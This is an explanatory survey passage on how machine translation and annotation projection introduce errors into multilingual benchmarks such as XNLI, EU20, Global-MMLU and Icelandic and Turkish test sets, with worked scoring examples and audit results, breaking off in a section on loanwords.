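# Evaluating language systems on machine-translated and projected corpora: how translation artefacts distort benchmark results

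## What are machine-translated and projected corpora, and why are systems tested on them?

A machine-translated benchmark is a test for language systems that researchers make by running an existing test, usually in English, through a translation system. A projected corpus is a collection of sentences whose labels a program copied, word by word, from the same sentences in another language. Researchers use both to measure how well a system handles a language such as Basque, Swahili or Slovak when nobody has written and labelled a large enough test in the language itself. A test made that way is called a native benchmark.

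### Items, labels and scores

A benchmark is a set of items, each of which pairs an input, such as an exam question with four options, with a label, the answer that counts as right. In natural language inference, the input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In tagging and parsing, every word has a label. Gold labels are those that people made or checked, while silver labels come from a program and have not been checked.

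A score measures how closely the system's output matches the labels. Readers can work out the usual scores by hand for the short sentence "Maria sent Peter old letters".

Accuracy is the share of right answers. A tagger that labels "old" as a noun and gets the other four words right has an accuracy of 4/5, or 80%. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%.

F1 suits answers that can be partly right. Suppose the question is what Maria sent, the label is "old letters" and the system answers "letters". Precision, the share of the system's words that are in the label, is 1/1. Recall, the share of the label's words that the system found, is 1/2. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

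A dependency parser links every word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically, and names the relation between them. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation.

| Word | Correct head and relation | Parser's head and relation | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
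| Maria | sent, subject | sent, subject | 1 | 1 |
| sent | none (root) | none (root) | 1 | 1 |
| Peter | sent, indirect object | sent, object | 1 | 0 |
| old | letters, modifier | Peter, modifier | 0 | 0 |
| letters | sent, object | sent, object | 1 | 1 |

This parser has a UAS of 4/5 (80%) and a LAS of 3/5 (60%).

### Two production lines

When one label covers a whole item, producers can translate the item and keep the label. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) began with 7,500 English premise–hypothesis pairs. For each validated pair, the original annotator and four other workers voted on the label. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately, so that the context of one would not affect the translation of the other, and the team copied the English labels onto the translations. Multiple-choice tests work the same way, so if option C was right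 in English, it counts as right in Slovak. A machine can replace the translators. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) translated five English tests with the commercial service DeepL, using markup tags to keep the parts of each item in place.

A gold label that is correct for the original text may be wrong for its translation. Agić and Schluter, in *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017), had people translate 1,332 inference pairs into four languages and then verify by hand that every copied label still held. Conneau and colleagues checked only a sample, for which two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples each in English and French. They recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This suggests that translation did not make a large share of the labels wrong, but a sample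 of this size could easily miss errors in a few percent of them, and it covers only one of the fourteen target languages.

Tagging and parsing need another method, because their labels are attached to individual words and translation moves words around. Annotation projection handles this with a word alignment, a list of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. For example, "Maria sent Peter old letters" becomes "María le envió a Pedro cartas viejas" in Spanish. An alignment program links "envió" to "sent", "cartas" to "letters" and "viejas" to "old", and a second program copies each English label along its link. "Le" and "a" have no English counterpart, so the procedure needs an extra rule for them. The sentence pair may come from a human translator, a machine translation system, or a text that already exists in both languages. Whether the English labels are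 gold or a parser's output, the Spanish labels are silver until somebody checks them.

Question answering combines the two methods when the label is a stretch of text inside a paragraph, because the text has to be translated and the label matched to the right words in the translation. For the test set XQuAD, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, put special symbols around each answer and told the translators to keep them in the matching place. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, translated training questions by machine, so they located the answers by word alignment and discarded the few questions where no word of the answer was aligned.

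### Training on translations and testing on them

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used machine translation for both training and testing. ChatGPT translated 158,000 English instructions into 26 languages for training. It also translated three English tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a passage) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Bad translations in the instructions would weaken the model, but researchers could detect this with a sound test. Bad translations in the test are harder to detect because researchers rely on the test itself to find problems.

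For a long time researchers mostly kept machines away from the test side. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, describe the standard habit as machine translation for training sets and human translation for test sets. Three set-ups grew up around that habit, and the 2020 paper by Artetxe and colleagues defines them by where the translation happens:

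- Zero-shot: the developer trains a multilingual model on English examples and tests it directly in the other language.
- Translate-train: a machine translates the English training examples into the other language, and the model learns from those.
- Translate-test: a machine translates the test into English, and an English model answers it.

Translate-test turns even a native benchmark into machine-translated text before the model processes it. It was the strongest baseline that Conneau and colleagues tried in 2018. For chat-style models, "zero-shot" has since also come to mean prompting without worked examples in any language.

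### Why translated tests spread

Researchers turned to machine-translated and projected corpora mainly because labelled tests were scarce. By the early 2020s, multilingual models had been trained on text in a hundred or more languages, but labelled tests existed for only a handful. Even XTREME-R, a large test collection that nominally spans 50 languages, has only three tasks out of ten that cover more than 15, as Choenni and colleagues point out. Writing a test from scratch in each language is expensive and slow. Machine translation is much cheaper, and Choenni and colleagues used it to put four tests into 198 languages.

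Trained annotators were scarce too. Conneau and colleagues wanted to keep the pool of annotators they already trusted and avoid training a new one for every language, whereas professional translators are easy to hire.

Translation also lets researchers compare scores across languages directly, because every language gets the same questions. For this reason, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote the reading questions for *The Belebele Benchmark* in English and had people translate them. Native test suites exist for the Scandinavian languages, German, Italian, Polish and others, but they differ in tasks and construction, as Thellmann, Stadler and Färber note in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*. A model's scores of 70% on a Polish suite and 65% on an Italian one therefore do not show which language it handles better.

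Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, first count comparable scores across languages among the benefits of automatic translation, but later write that automatically translated tests cannot guarantee such comparisons unless people validate the translations. Their later position seems better. The questions share an English source, but translation error rates vary by target language, so the translated tests may not be equally hard.

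Developers have often accepted that risk to cover more languages. Three models for all 24 official EU languages appeared around late 2024. Two of them, EuroLLM and Teuken-7B, were tested on machine-translated benchmarks. The third, Salamandra, was tested on benchmarks that people had written or translated, but these did not cover all the languages.

The most common sets differ widely in who translated them. Two are based on MMLU. OpenAI released MMMLU, and *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Global-MMLU.

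| Test set | Content | Languages | Translation by | Details | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 7,500 inference pairs | 15 with English | people | professionals; labels copied from English | Conneau and colleagues |
| XQuAD | 1,190 questions on 240 paragraphs | 10, plus English | people | professionals; symbols mark the answers | Artetxe and colleagues |
| Belebele | 900 reading questions | 122 language variants | people | no machine translation; a second person proofread | Bandarkar and colleagues |
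| MMMLU | MMLU | 14 | people | professionals | Singh and colleagues |
| Okapi | ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU | 26 at first release | machine | ChatGPT | Lai and colleagues |
| EU20 | ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K | 20 European | machine | DeepL; no human validation at release | Thellmann and colleagues |
| Global-MMLU | MMLU | 42 with English | both | Google Translate, with human edits or translations for some languages | Singh and colleagues |

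The entry for Global-MMLU covers languages with very different amounts of human translation. Fourteen languages have professional translations or edits, and sixteen have only machine translations. The remaining eleven, including Czech, Turkish and Ukrainian, are classed as "community translated", but a language needed only 50 human-translated items to qualify. Volunteers edited an average of 362 items per language, in a test of about 14,000. A Czech score on the full set is therefore based mostly on unedited Google Translate output.

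*Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes an ongoing project by the European Commission's translation service and a network of university translation programmes to produce human-translated versions of MMLU in 11 European languages. Master's students are translating and revising the text.

### Translationese

Human translation removes many errors from a test, but translated text still differs from text first written in the language, even when every sentence is correct. The linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the word "translationese" for these regular differences in 1986. Researchers usually list four features of translationese.

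Simplification means using a narrower, plainer vocabulary, so "trudged", "strolled" and "ambled" are all translated as the ordinary verb for walking. Explicitation means stating what the original left the reader to infer, such as by adding "therefore" between "The train was late" and "She missed the interview". Normalisation makes unusual wording more standard. For example, "I ain't seen nothing" becomes the standard Spanish "No he visto nada", which loses the speaker's dialect.

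Interference occurs when features of the source language carry over into the translation. For example, English needs the subject pronouns in "She said she was tired", but Spanish normally leaves them out. The literal translation, "Ella dijo que ella estaba cansada", is grammatical, but a Spanish writer would more likely write "Dijo que estaba cansada".

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, measured the loss of variety by comparing 100-megabyte samples of native English web text with English that a model had translated from 24 languages. The native sample contained about 836,000 distinct word forms, while the translated samples contained between roughly 351,000 and 611,000. Most benchmarks are translated out of English rather than into it, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not give its size in any particular test. Kunz also reviews earlier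 work in which simple classifiers separated translated from native text, and even identified the source language, more reliably than professional translators could. A language model under test can therefore pick up these traces too.

### What the score mixes together

A score on a translated or projected corpus reflects both the system's ability and the properties of the translation, and the score alone does not separate them. In one XNLI example, the English premise had someone standing and the hypothesis used the word "upright", so the label was entailment. The Chinese translation turned "upright" into "sitting upright", which made the two sentences contradict each other, but the pair kept its entailment label. A system that understands the Chinese is therefore marked wrong, while one that misreads it may be marked right. Conneau and colleagues had to search for this example and took that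 as a sign that such cases are rare in their corpus. However, professional translators produced that translation, and machine translation that nobody checks could introduce more errors.

Simple arithmetic shows the effect on a whole test. Let *e* be the share of items that translation has spoiled, *a* the system's accuracy on the sound items and *b* its accuracy on the spoiled ones. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*.

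Suppose a system answers 90% of sound items correctly on a four-option test in which 5% of the items are spoiled. If the spoiled items are unanswerable and the system guesses, *b* is 25% and the score is 86.75%. If the translation has made a different option correct and the system always chooses it, *b* is zero and the score is 85.5%. A reader who sees only the final score cannot work out the 90% from it.

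Translationese can also change *a* itself, even when it spoils no items. Barth and Rehm expect translation artefacts, meaning any properties an item owes to its translation, to lower the quality of an evaluation in most cases, but acknowledge that some models could benefit from them. Choenni and colleagues stress the risk of overestimating performance, because sentences that keep English patterns are easier for a model that learned the task in English. Whether a score is too high or too low therefore depends on the model as well as the test. This matters for a test's construct validity (whether it measures the ability it is meant to measure) and its proxy validity (whether it leads to the same conclusions as a native test would).

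*XNLIeu* (2024) provides a machine-translated inference test in Basque, a version corrected by professional translators, and a separate native test. Machine translation often changed the meaning, which the translators corrected. Translate-train was the best method on all three tests, but its lead was smaller on the native one. A developer who had only the translated versions would therefore have picked the right method but overestimated how much it helps.

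## What goes wrong when a test item is machine-translated, and how often?

A translation error affects a score when it changes which answer is right or how easy that answer is to find. A wrong preposition usually does neither, but a wrong unit in an arithmetic problem can change the answer even if the sentence reads well.

Many of the documented cases come from EU20, the set of DeepL translations. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compares EU20 items with their English originals and separates errors introduced by the translation (target-side) from errors already in the English (source-side).

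### Mistranslated key words

In a French MMLU item, "Wrong" became "Faux". The English word expressed a moral judgement, but "faux" means untrue, so the French item calls for a judgement of fact. In a Danish item from the science test ARC, "shorter distance" became "kortere tid" (shorter time), so a stopping distance became a stopping time. The two are not interchangeable, because with the same brakes, halving a car's speed halves its stopping time but cuts its stopping distance to about a quarter. In both cases a model solved the English item and failed the translation. One failure cannot prove that the translation was to blame, but it is easy to see how these errors could have caused the failures.

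Machine translation can change the units in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. In a Slovene item, feet and cubic feet became metres and cubic metres. Such a change is harmless if it applies to every quantity, because the arithmetic stays the same. It breaks the problem if one quantity keeps its old unit, or if the solution needs a conversion, such as from cubic feet to gallons. Thellmann and colleagues judged that the Slovene change invalidated the calculation. They said the same of a Romanian item about the price of nuts, in which kilograms replaced pounds throughout. That seems too strict, since the sum in dollars is the same.

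One Danish translation converted both the number and the unit, so Tim lives 2 miles from school in the English item and 3 km away in the Danish one. The conversion is sensible to a human reader, but the answer key is still based on the 2 in the English item. If the problem asked for the length of a round trip, the correct Danish answer would be 6, but the answer in the key would be 4.

Other EU20 items went wrong in similar ways:

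| Test and language | English | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, French | a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts | later "cette patiente", a female patient | a male medical condition becomes normal female development |
| MMLU, French | 600 C.E. to 1450 C.E. | 600 to 1450 before our era | the history question concerns the wrong period |
| MMLU, Romanian | the estates of two dead people sue a company | their wealth sues it | the legal party that can sue disappears |
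| MMLU, Danish | a 200-acre tract | 200 acres, later 200 hectares | the land grows about 2.5 times partway through the case |
| MMLU, Slovene | "in conformity without resolve" | in conformity with the decision | a historical statement reverses its meaning |
| GSM8K, Estonian | workers who play Santa's elves | workers who play ghosts or goblins | the story is odd, but the sum should survive |

### Options translated without their question

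Producers often send a question and its options to the translation system as separate texts. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace many faults in Ukrainian tests to this practice, which Global-MMLU followed. For example, some MMLU questions list numbered statements and offer options such as "Only I", where "I" is a Roman numeral. Translated without the question, this option became "Тільки я" ("only me") in a Ukrainian version. A system could probably infer the intended meaning from the neighbouring options, so this item may still be answerable.

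HellaSwag is more fragile because its options are sentence endings that must fit the passage grammatically. One item describes a girl doing a high jump and breaks off after the word "We". The correct ending is that we then see a replay. In Okapi's Ukrainian version, the passage ends with "Ми" (we) and the correct ending repeats the subject, giving roughly "We then we see a replay". One wrong ending, about a girl throwing a white ball, continues the sentence smoothly. A model that selects the most natural continuation is therefore less likely to choose the correct ending.

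### Lost structure and formatting

A translation system can also damage the parts of an item that are not ordinary prose. In MMLU's formal logic questions, a dot between two expressions means "and". The Slovene and Estonian versions of two such items replace the dot with a hyphen, which makes the formulas meaningless.

In a Slovene item on moral judgements, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno" (not wrong, not wrong). If the first was the right answer, it no longer appears in the item. If the second was right, a system that can work out the answer still has to pick between two identical options, only one of which is scored as correct.

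Machine translation sometimes drops text. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, a separate quality study of EU20, Thellmann and colleagues searched every file for missing content. Of the 10,042 HellaSwag items used for testing, 327 (3.3%) had empty answer options in at least one language, and 257 of those had them in two or more. The likely cause is again that DeepL handled the endings badly because they are fragments. Counted language by language, about 0.5% of the translated HellaSwag test items lacked some content, as did 0.2% of those in MMLU. The position of the correct answer always matched the English original.

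The study also found mistakes in how the files were put together, including in the few worked examples that evaluators often show a model before the test question. EU20's translated ARC examples mixed the easy and hard parts of the test, while the English examples came from the same part as the question. English and translated scores obtained with worked examples are therefore not strictly comparable.

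HellaSwag's worked examples came from the test items themselves, so a model could be shown the answer to a question it was about to be asked, but this has little effect on scores. The pool of examples held 99 of about 10,000 test items, and a draw of ten includes any given one of the 99 about a tenth of the time, so the chance that a question's answer leaks is about 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. Even a system that otherwise guesses among four options would gain less than 0.1 percentage points.

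### Grammar that gives an option away

Translation can make an item easier. In WinoGrande, a system decides which of two nouns fills a blank. In one item, people worried that wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but one was not ruined. English "was" fits either noun. Ukrainian marks gender on the past-tense verb, and the translation that Yukhymenko and colleagues found in MuBench, a collection of tests in 61 languages, uses the neuter form "було". "Ліжко" (bed) is neuter and "ковдра" (blanket) is feminine, so the verb matches only the bed, which is the right answer. A system that knows Ukrainian genders can therefore answer correctly from the grammar alone.

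The ending can also point to the wrong noun, because a translator who sees only the blank has to choose a gender. This penalizes systems that handle the grammar well. The problem should be less common in English tests translated into languages with little grammatical gender.

### Faults already in the English

An ARC item in English mistakenly says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version translates this literally as "terrestrische Pflanzen". The error is in the English original, so English-language systems face it too, although a German reader would probably blame the translator. It lowers the quality of the test without putting German at a disadvantage. Another ARC item has the awkward phrase "rate of speed", which the Danish version simplifies to "samme hastighed" (same speed). This wording is better than the original, so the item could be slightly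 easier in Danish.

Errors in the English source are common enough to confuse an audit, because an auditor who reads only the translation cannot tell them from translation errors. Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check the English, and it flagged some fault in about 15% of a sample of 651 item–language pairs, though most of these faults were presumably minor. When professional translators marked errors in the translations, about 8% of their marks fell on passages linked to a fault in the English.

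### The Icelandic audit

The clearest evidence on how often items go wrong comes from Icelandic. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked twelve test sets connected with two public leaderboards, one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other by the European project EuroEval. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled a random sample of about 10% of each set, up to 250 items.

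Each annotator labelled every item "OK" if it was valid, "F" if it was flawed (with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary), or "IC" if it was incorrect, severely flawed, or clearly or poorly machine-translated. The team measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Test set | Origin | Items sampled | Agreement | Result |
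|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | machine translation | 250 of 9,368 | 0.22 | no valid items |
| MMLU | machine translation | 28 of 277 | 0.31 | under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | machine translation | 112 of 1,116 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% IC |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | machine translation, most names made Icelandic | 112 of 1,119 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% IC |
| MultiWikiQA | questions written by a language model | 250 of 5,004 | 0.71 | under half valid |
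| Belebele | human translation, according to its makers | 90 of 900 | 0.49 | rather few valid items |
| WinoGrande | human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 of 1,088 | 0.54 | no IC items |

Annotators agreed least on the sets with the worst results. This casts little doubt on the HellaSwag result, because they disagreed only about whether an item was flawed or severely flawed, and none of them called any item valid. The MMLU figure is less reliable. With 28 items, "under 10%" means fewer than three, and the confidence interval for agreement runs from 0.01 to 0.62.

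The two versions of ARC are the most useful comparison because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated both. Their shares of valid items differ by 35 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance in sampling 112 items, though the weaker agreement on EuroEval's version makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. The difference probably comes from the translation procedure, such as the instructions given to the model. Knowing which system translated a test is therefore little help in judging the test's quality.

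Even the better version has serious faults. Miðeind's translation replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, apparently on instruction. In a question about the process Louis Pasteur created to reduce bacteria in milk, his name became "Louis Guðmundsson". EuroEval's version of the question "Which protist is a bi-flagellate autotroph?" mistranslates "protist" and leaves the last two words in English. Another item in that version consists of the Icelandic word "gös" (gases) repeated 399 times. EuroEval's software has a filter for very repetitive items, but the published file still contains this one.

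Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation for at least part of the Icelandic version of Belebele, although the benchmark's makers state that they used none. In one item, all the options are countries or other political entities and the right answer is Turkey, but the Icelandic option reads "kalkúnn", the bird, instead of "Tyrkland". No one fluent in both languages would make that mistake while looking at the whole item.

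Several Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, came to a similar suspicion about MMMLU, OpenAI's professionally translated version of MMLU. They noticed that the Hindi items read like old machine translation and contained ungrammatical constructions. In a blind comparison of three versions of 50 items, they gave 45% of their votes to a fresh translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38% to Gemini's edit of the MMMLU text, and at most 17% to the original. This was a small test of preference, but it suggests that datasets labelled "human-translated" need checking too.

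The Icelandic labels are partly circular as evidence about machine translation, because an item can be labelled IC for being "clearly machine-translated". For some sets, the annotators also knew that the items were machine-translated. This could have inflated the number of IC labels for items that are merely clumsy, but it doesn't account for errors such as the repeated "gös" or the missing Turkey.

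### EU20 across 20 languages

EU20 is too large for any team of native speakers to read in full, so the *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* study relied on automatic judges. The xCOMET-XXL model compared each translation with its English source and scored its quality from 0 to 1. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large) marked individual errors. An item counted as clean if at least two of the three language models found no errors.

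| Test | Typical length in words | Median quality score | Items judged clean | Accuracy errors rated major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% | 87.6% |

Most of the errors were in meaning rather than style, and the judges rated most of the meaning errors as major. HellaSwag came last by a wide margin, as it did in Icelandic, even though the translators and judges were different.

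Tests with longer items have a smaller share of clean items. A rough calculation suggests that length could explain much of the difference. If every word carried the same risk of an error as in ARC, an item of about 150 words would be clean 26% of the time, not far above the 19% observed for HellaSwag. HellaSwag's sentence fragments may account for some of the remaining gap. Its wrong endings may also contribute, because they are often deliberately odd and an automatic judge may mistake them for bad translations.

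Machine translation can also drop whole passages from long texts. *TabiBERT* (2025) presents a collection of Turkish tests, including six sets that GPT-4.1 translated and native speakers then audited. The errors that changed the meaning were mainly missing titles or sections in long inputs, altered numbers and wrong technical terms. They clustered in translations of unusual length. In a separate sample of 17 such translations, 65% had errors.

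Translation quality varied less between languages than between tests. The typical quality score was 0.87 to 0.88 for German, Danish and Swedish, about 0.77 for Greek and Estonian, and 0.75 for Latvian. In the Latvian version of HellaSwag, the judges found errors of meaning in 74.4% of items.

The choice of translation service mattered even less. Thellmann and colleagues compared the EU20 (DeepL), Okapi (ChatGPT) and Global-MMLU (Google Translate with human edits) versions of 2,378 MMLU items in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. DeepL had the highest median in all five languages, but usually by a few hundredths. In German the medians were 0.96 for DeepL, 0.95 for Google and 0.94 for ChatGPT. On HellaSwag the results were mixed, with ChatGPT ahead of DeepL in Spanish, French and Romanian.

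The human-edited version scored lowest on xCOMET-XXL in three of the five languages. Either the edits did little to improve the translations, or the metric is biased towards DeepL's phrasing over a human editor's. The study favours the second explanation. If it is right, small differences in this score are a poor guide to which translation makes the better test.

The shares of clean items are probably too high, and an error rate for a translated test means little unless we know who or what counted the errors. In *Quantifying the Impact*, GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the EU20 translations of ARC, MMLU and GSM8K it examined, whereas the three older judges had called more than half the items in each of these tests clean. Professional translators marked an average of about six errors per item in 225 EU20 items across nine languages, while Llama 4 marked 1.3 per item in the same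 set.

### Seventeen Turkish datasets

Umutlu, Cengiz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages*, report that 70% of the Turkish test sets they examined fell short of their standard. They took 100 random items from each of 17 widely used sets, and three annotators from a group of 31 judged each item on six criteria: a correct answer, correct grammar, coherence, clear and fluent wording, correct technical terms, and a fit with everyday Turkish life. The last criterion excluded references to foreign legal systems and units such as feet and gallons. To pass, a set needed at least 90% of its items to meet each criterion by majority vote, and five sets did.

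The 17 sets include Turkish tweets and several human translations, such as XQuAD and XNLI, so the 70% is not a failure rate for machine translation. The tweets did very badly on grammar, and so did MKQA, a human translation of questions that people had typed into Google. MMLU-Pro-TR, a harder version of MMLU that was translated by Gemini 1.5 Pro under human oversight, passed on all six criteria, while STSb-TR, a machine-translated test of whether two sentences mean the same, did not pass.

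The threshold is also lenient about wrong answer keys, the errors that matter most. A set can pass with a wrong key on 10 of its 100 sampled items, which is enough to lower a good system's score by several points, yet it can fail because of spelling mistakes that would not hinder any current model. Umutlu and colleagues weight all six criteria equally, which suits a study of language quality better than a study of whether scores are accurate.

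### What the error rates leave open

All three audits count faults, but a faulty item may still be answerable. In Ukrainian versions of MMLU, Yukhymenko and colleagues found "parental care for offspring" with the wrong preposition, an error that a native speaker would notice but that would not stop them from answering the question. Ingimundarson and colleagues accept that a language model might make sense of a very poor translation, and they did not test how the faults affect scores or rankings. In EU20, models answered items with translation errors correctly less often, but many models still got such items right.

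Fluent wording doesn't guarantee that an item is valid either. Crowd workers rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic questions from MultiWikiQA at 2.68 out of 3, but in the Icelandic audit, fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One asks about the parents of a man whom the article never mentions. These questions were written by a language model, not translated, but translated items can also be fluent and wrong. A Danish problem with 3 km in place of 2 miles would get top marks for fluency.

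The audits cover files that older systems produced, such as the ChatGPT of 2023 and, for the Icelandic ARC, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they also do not give the error rate of translation in late 2026. In a 2024 comparison of English-to-Icelandic translation, human raters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9 points out of 100, against 84.9 for the best system and 93.1 for human translators. Better methods help even with modest models. Yukhymenko and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate MMLU into Ukrainian by drafting several versions, ranking them and correcting the best. Another model, used as a judge, rated the result above Global-MMLU's text for 8,750 of 14,042 items and below it for 2,016.

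Some recent tests are translated much better than the Icelandic ones. *PISA-Bench* (2025) used GPT-4 to translate questions from the international PISA school tests into five languages. Native speakers reviewed 50 items per language and found between 76% (Spanish) and 88% (French) free of errors. No item had more than one major error. However, all five are widely spoken languages for which machine translation has long worked well.

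*SEATauBench* (2026) covers Chinese, Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It tests AI agents that operate software while serving a customer, so a mistranslated booking code can make a task impossible. Native speakers checked between 167 and 254 pieces of text per language, and the number of major faults stayed within a preset limit in all five. Even so, 92% of the airline tasks were solvable in English but only 82% in Indonesian.

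Better translators do not fix the test files already in circulation. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding the Icelandic HellaSwag. Miðeind leaves it out, and EuroEval does not publish results on it, but in October 2025 anyone could still run a model on it with EuroEval's software.

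## Do foreign borrowings and traces of English change the score?

Foreign words and foreign-sounding phrases in a translated test are not always mistakes. The English words "bi-flagellate autotroph" are an error in an Icelandic science question, but "deal" in a French newspaper is ordinary French. Traces of English can raise or lower a score, depending on the model, and the effect on strong models usually seems to be small. No study has isolated the effect of borrowings, so the evidence comes from experiments that changed more than that, such as every noun in a question or the wording of the whole item.

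### Which foreign words are errors

A borrowing is a word that one language has taken from another. *ConLoan* (Ahmadi, Hess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes borrowings that carry over the foreign word itself, such as French "best-seller", from those that copy only its structure or meaning. English "loanword", for example, is a loan translation, or calque, because it translates German "Lehnwort" part by part. A translated test can contain all of these, as well as words that the translator left in English.

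| Kind | Example | Is it an error in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Established loanword | French "deal" | no |
| Respelled loanword | Greek "ασανσέρ" (lift), from French "ascenseur" | no, if the spelling is the usual one |
| Part-foreign word (loanblend) | Greek "σουβλατζής" (souvlaki maker), with a Turkish ending | no |
| Established loan translation | Kurdish "da-bezandin", modelled on "download" | no |
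| Extended meaning | German "Kopf" with new uses copied from English "head" | no, once speakers have adopted it |
| Untranslated word | "bi-flagellate autotroph" in an Icelandic question | usually |
| New word-for-word copy | Korean "도전과제", literally "challenge task" | often, because it sounds awkward |

Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025), in *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, treat a foreign word as a loanword if people who speak only the borrowing language use it. "Deal" passes this test in French. "Really" does not pass in a Kurdish message that begins "really ha, nizanim" (really, huh, I don't know), because the writer has switched to English for one word, which linguists call code-switching.

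Usage also differs between fields and countries. In *Science Across Languages* (2025), scientists reviewed machine translations of scientific articles, and many wanted some technical terms left in English. Korean speakers tended to favour this more than French speakers, though the comparison seems to involve only a few people. One participant suggested printing the English term in brackets after the translated one.

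Translating every word can make a text worse. *OLA* (2026) gave language models questions that mixed Korean and English, and some of the answers contained stiff word-for-word translations, such as "도전과제", where an English word spelled in Korean letters would have sounded natural. The number of English words in a test is therefore a poor measure of its translation errors.

### How often translators keep English words

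The best recent figures come from medical leaflets. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate 22 documents about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. They listed 213 English medical terms from the documents and counted how many appeared unchanged in each translation. They also grouped the languages by how much web text each has.

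| Language | Amount of web text | English terms kept | Correlation with similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | low | 68.2% | +0.19 |
| Vietnamese | high | 25.1% | −0.33 |
| Haitian Creole | low | 24.3% | −0.38 |
| Korean | medium | 22.2% | −0.35 |
| Spanish | high | 21.2% | −0.58 |
| Arabic | medium | 20.2% | −0.09 |
| Chinese | high | 19.1% | −0.43 |
| Russian | high | 16.7% | −0.38 |

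On average, the models kept 46.3% of the English terms in the low-resource languages and about 21% in the others. However, the low-resource group contains only Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and the Haitian Creole figure is slightly below the Vietnamese one. The high average is due to Tagalog, in which medical writing often keeps English words such as "chemotherapy". It is not evidence that models generally use more English in low-resource languages.

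The share of terms kept also depends on the translator. GPT-5.1 kept 34.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 each kept between 23% and 27%.

Counting exact matches also misses many borrowings. It would miss the Tagalog word "kanser", a respelling of "cancer", but would count Spanish "tumor" as retained English if "tumor" were on the list. The same problem affects a second count, in which Anyaegbuna and colleagues searched the Haitian Creole translations for 175 French medical terms and found only 1.0% of them. Haitian Creole respells its many French-derived words, so an exact search for French "vaccin" would not find "vaksen". The researchers' conclusion that the models prefer medical vocabulary derived from English is therefore doubtful.

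The last column of the table concerns a possible flaw in how researchers check translations. Each model translated its own output back into English, and a program called LaBSE scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. English words left in the translation come back unchanged, so they might make a poor translation look faithful. If so, translations with more English terms should have higher similarity scores.

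For the two low-resource languages together, Anyaegbuna and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained English and the similarity score (+0.018, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). This figure combines a weak positive correlation in Tagalog, which could be due to chance, with a clear negative one in Haitian Creole. The correlation was also negative in the other six languages. They took this as evidence that retained English does not inflate the score.

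The type of document could also explain the negative correlations. Vaccine leaflets averaged a similarity score of 0.919, compared with 0.984 for cancer leaflets. If the vaccine leaflets also kept more English, such as the names "MMR" and "Tdap", the correlations would be negative even if keeping English terms had no effect on similarity. Comparing translations of the same leaflet would remove this problem.

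### How language models handle loanwords

Ahmadi and colleagues built the ConLoan dataset to compare loanwords with native words in otherwise matching sentences. They took sentences in ten languages from existing translated corpora, and annotators replaced each loanword with a native word if they knew one. In one Greek sentence, for example, they replaced "ασανσέρ" ("lift") with "ανελκυστήρα". The annotators marked 11,380 loanwords and found native replacements for 6,348 of them. A translator trying to avoid loanwords would therefore often have no obvious alternative.

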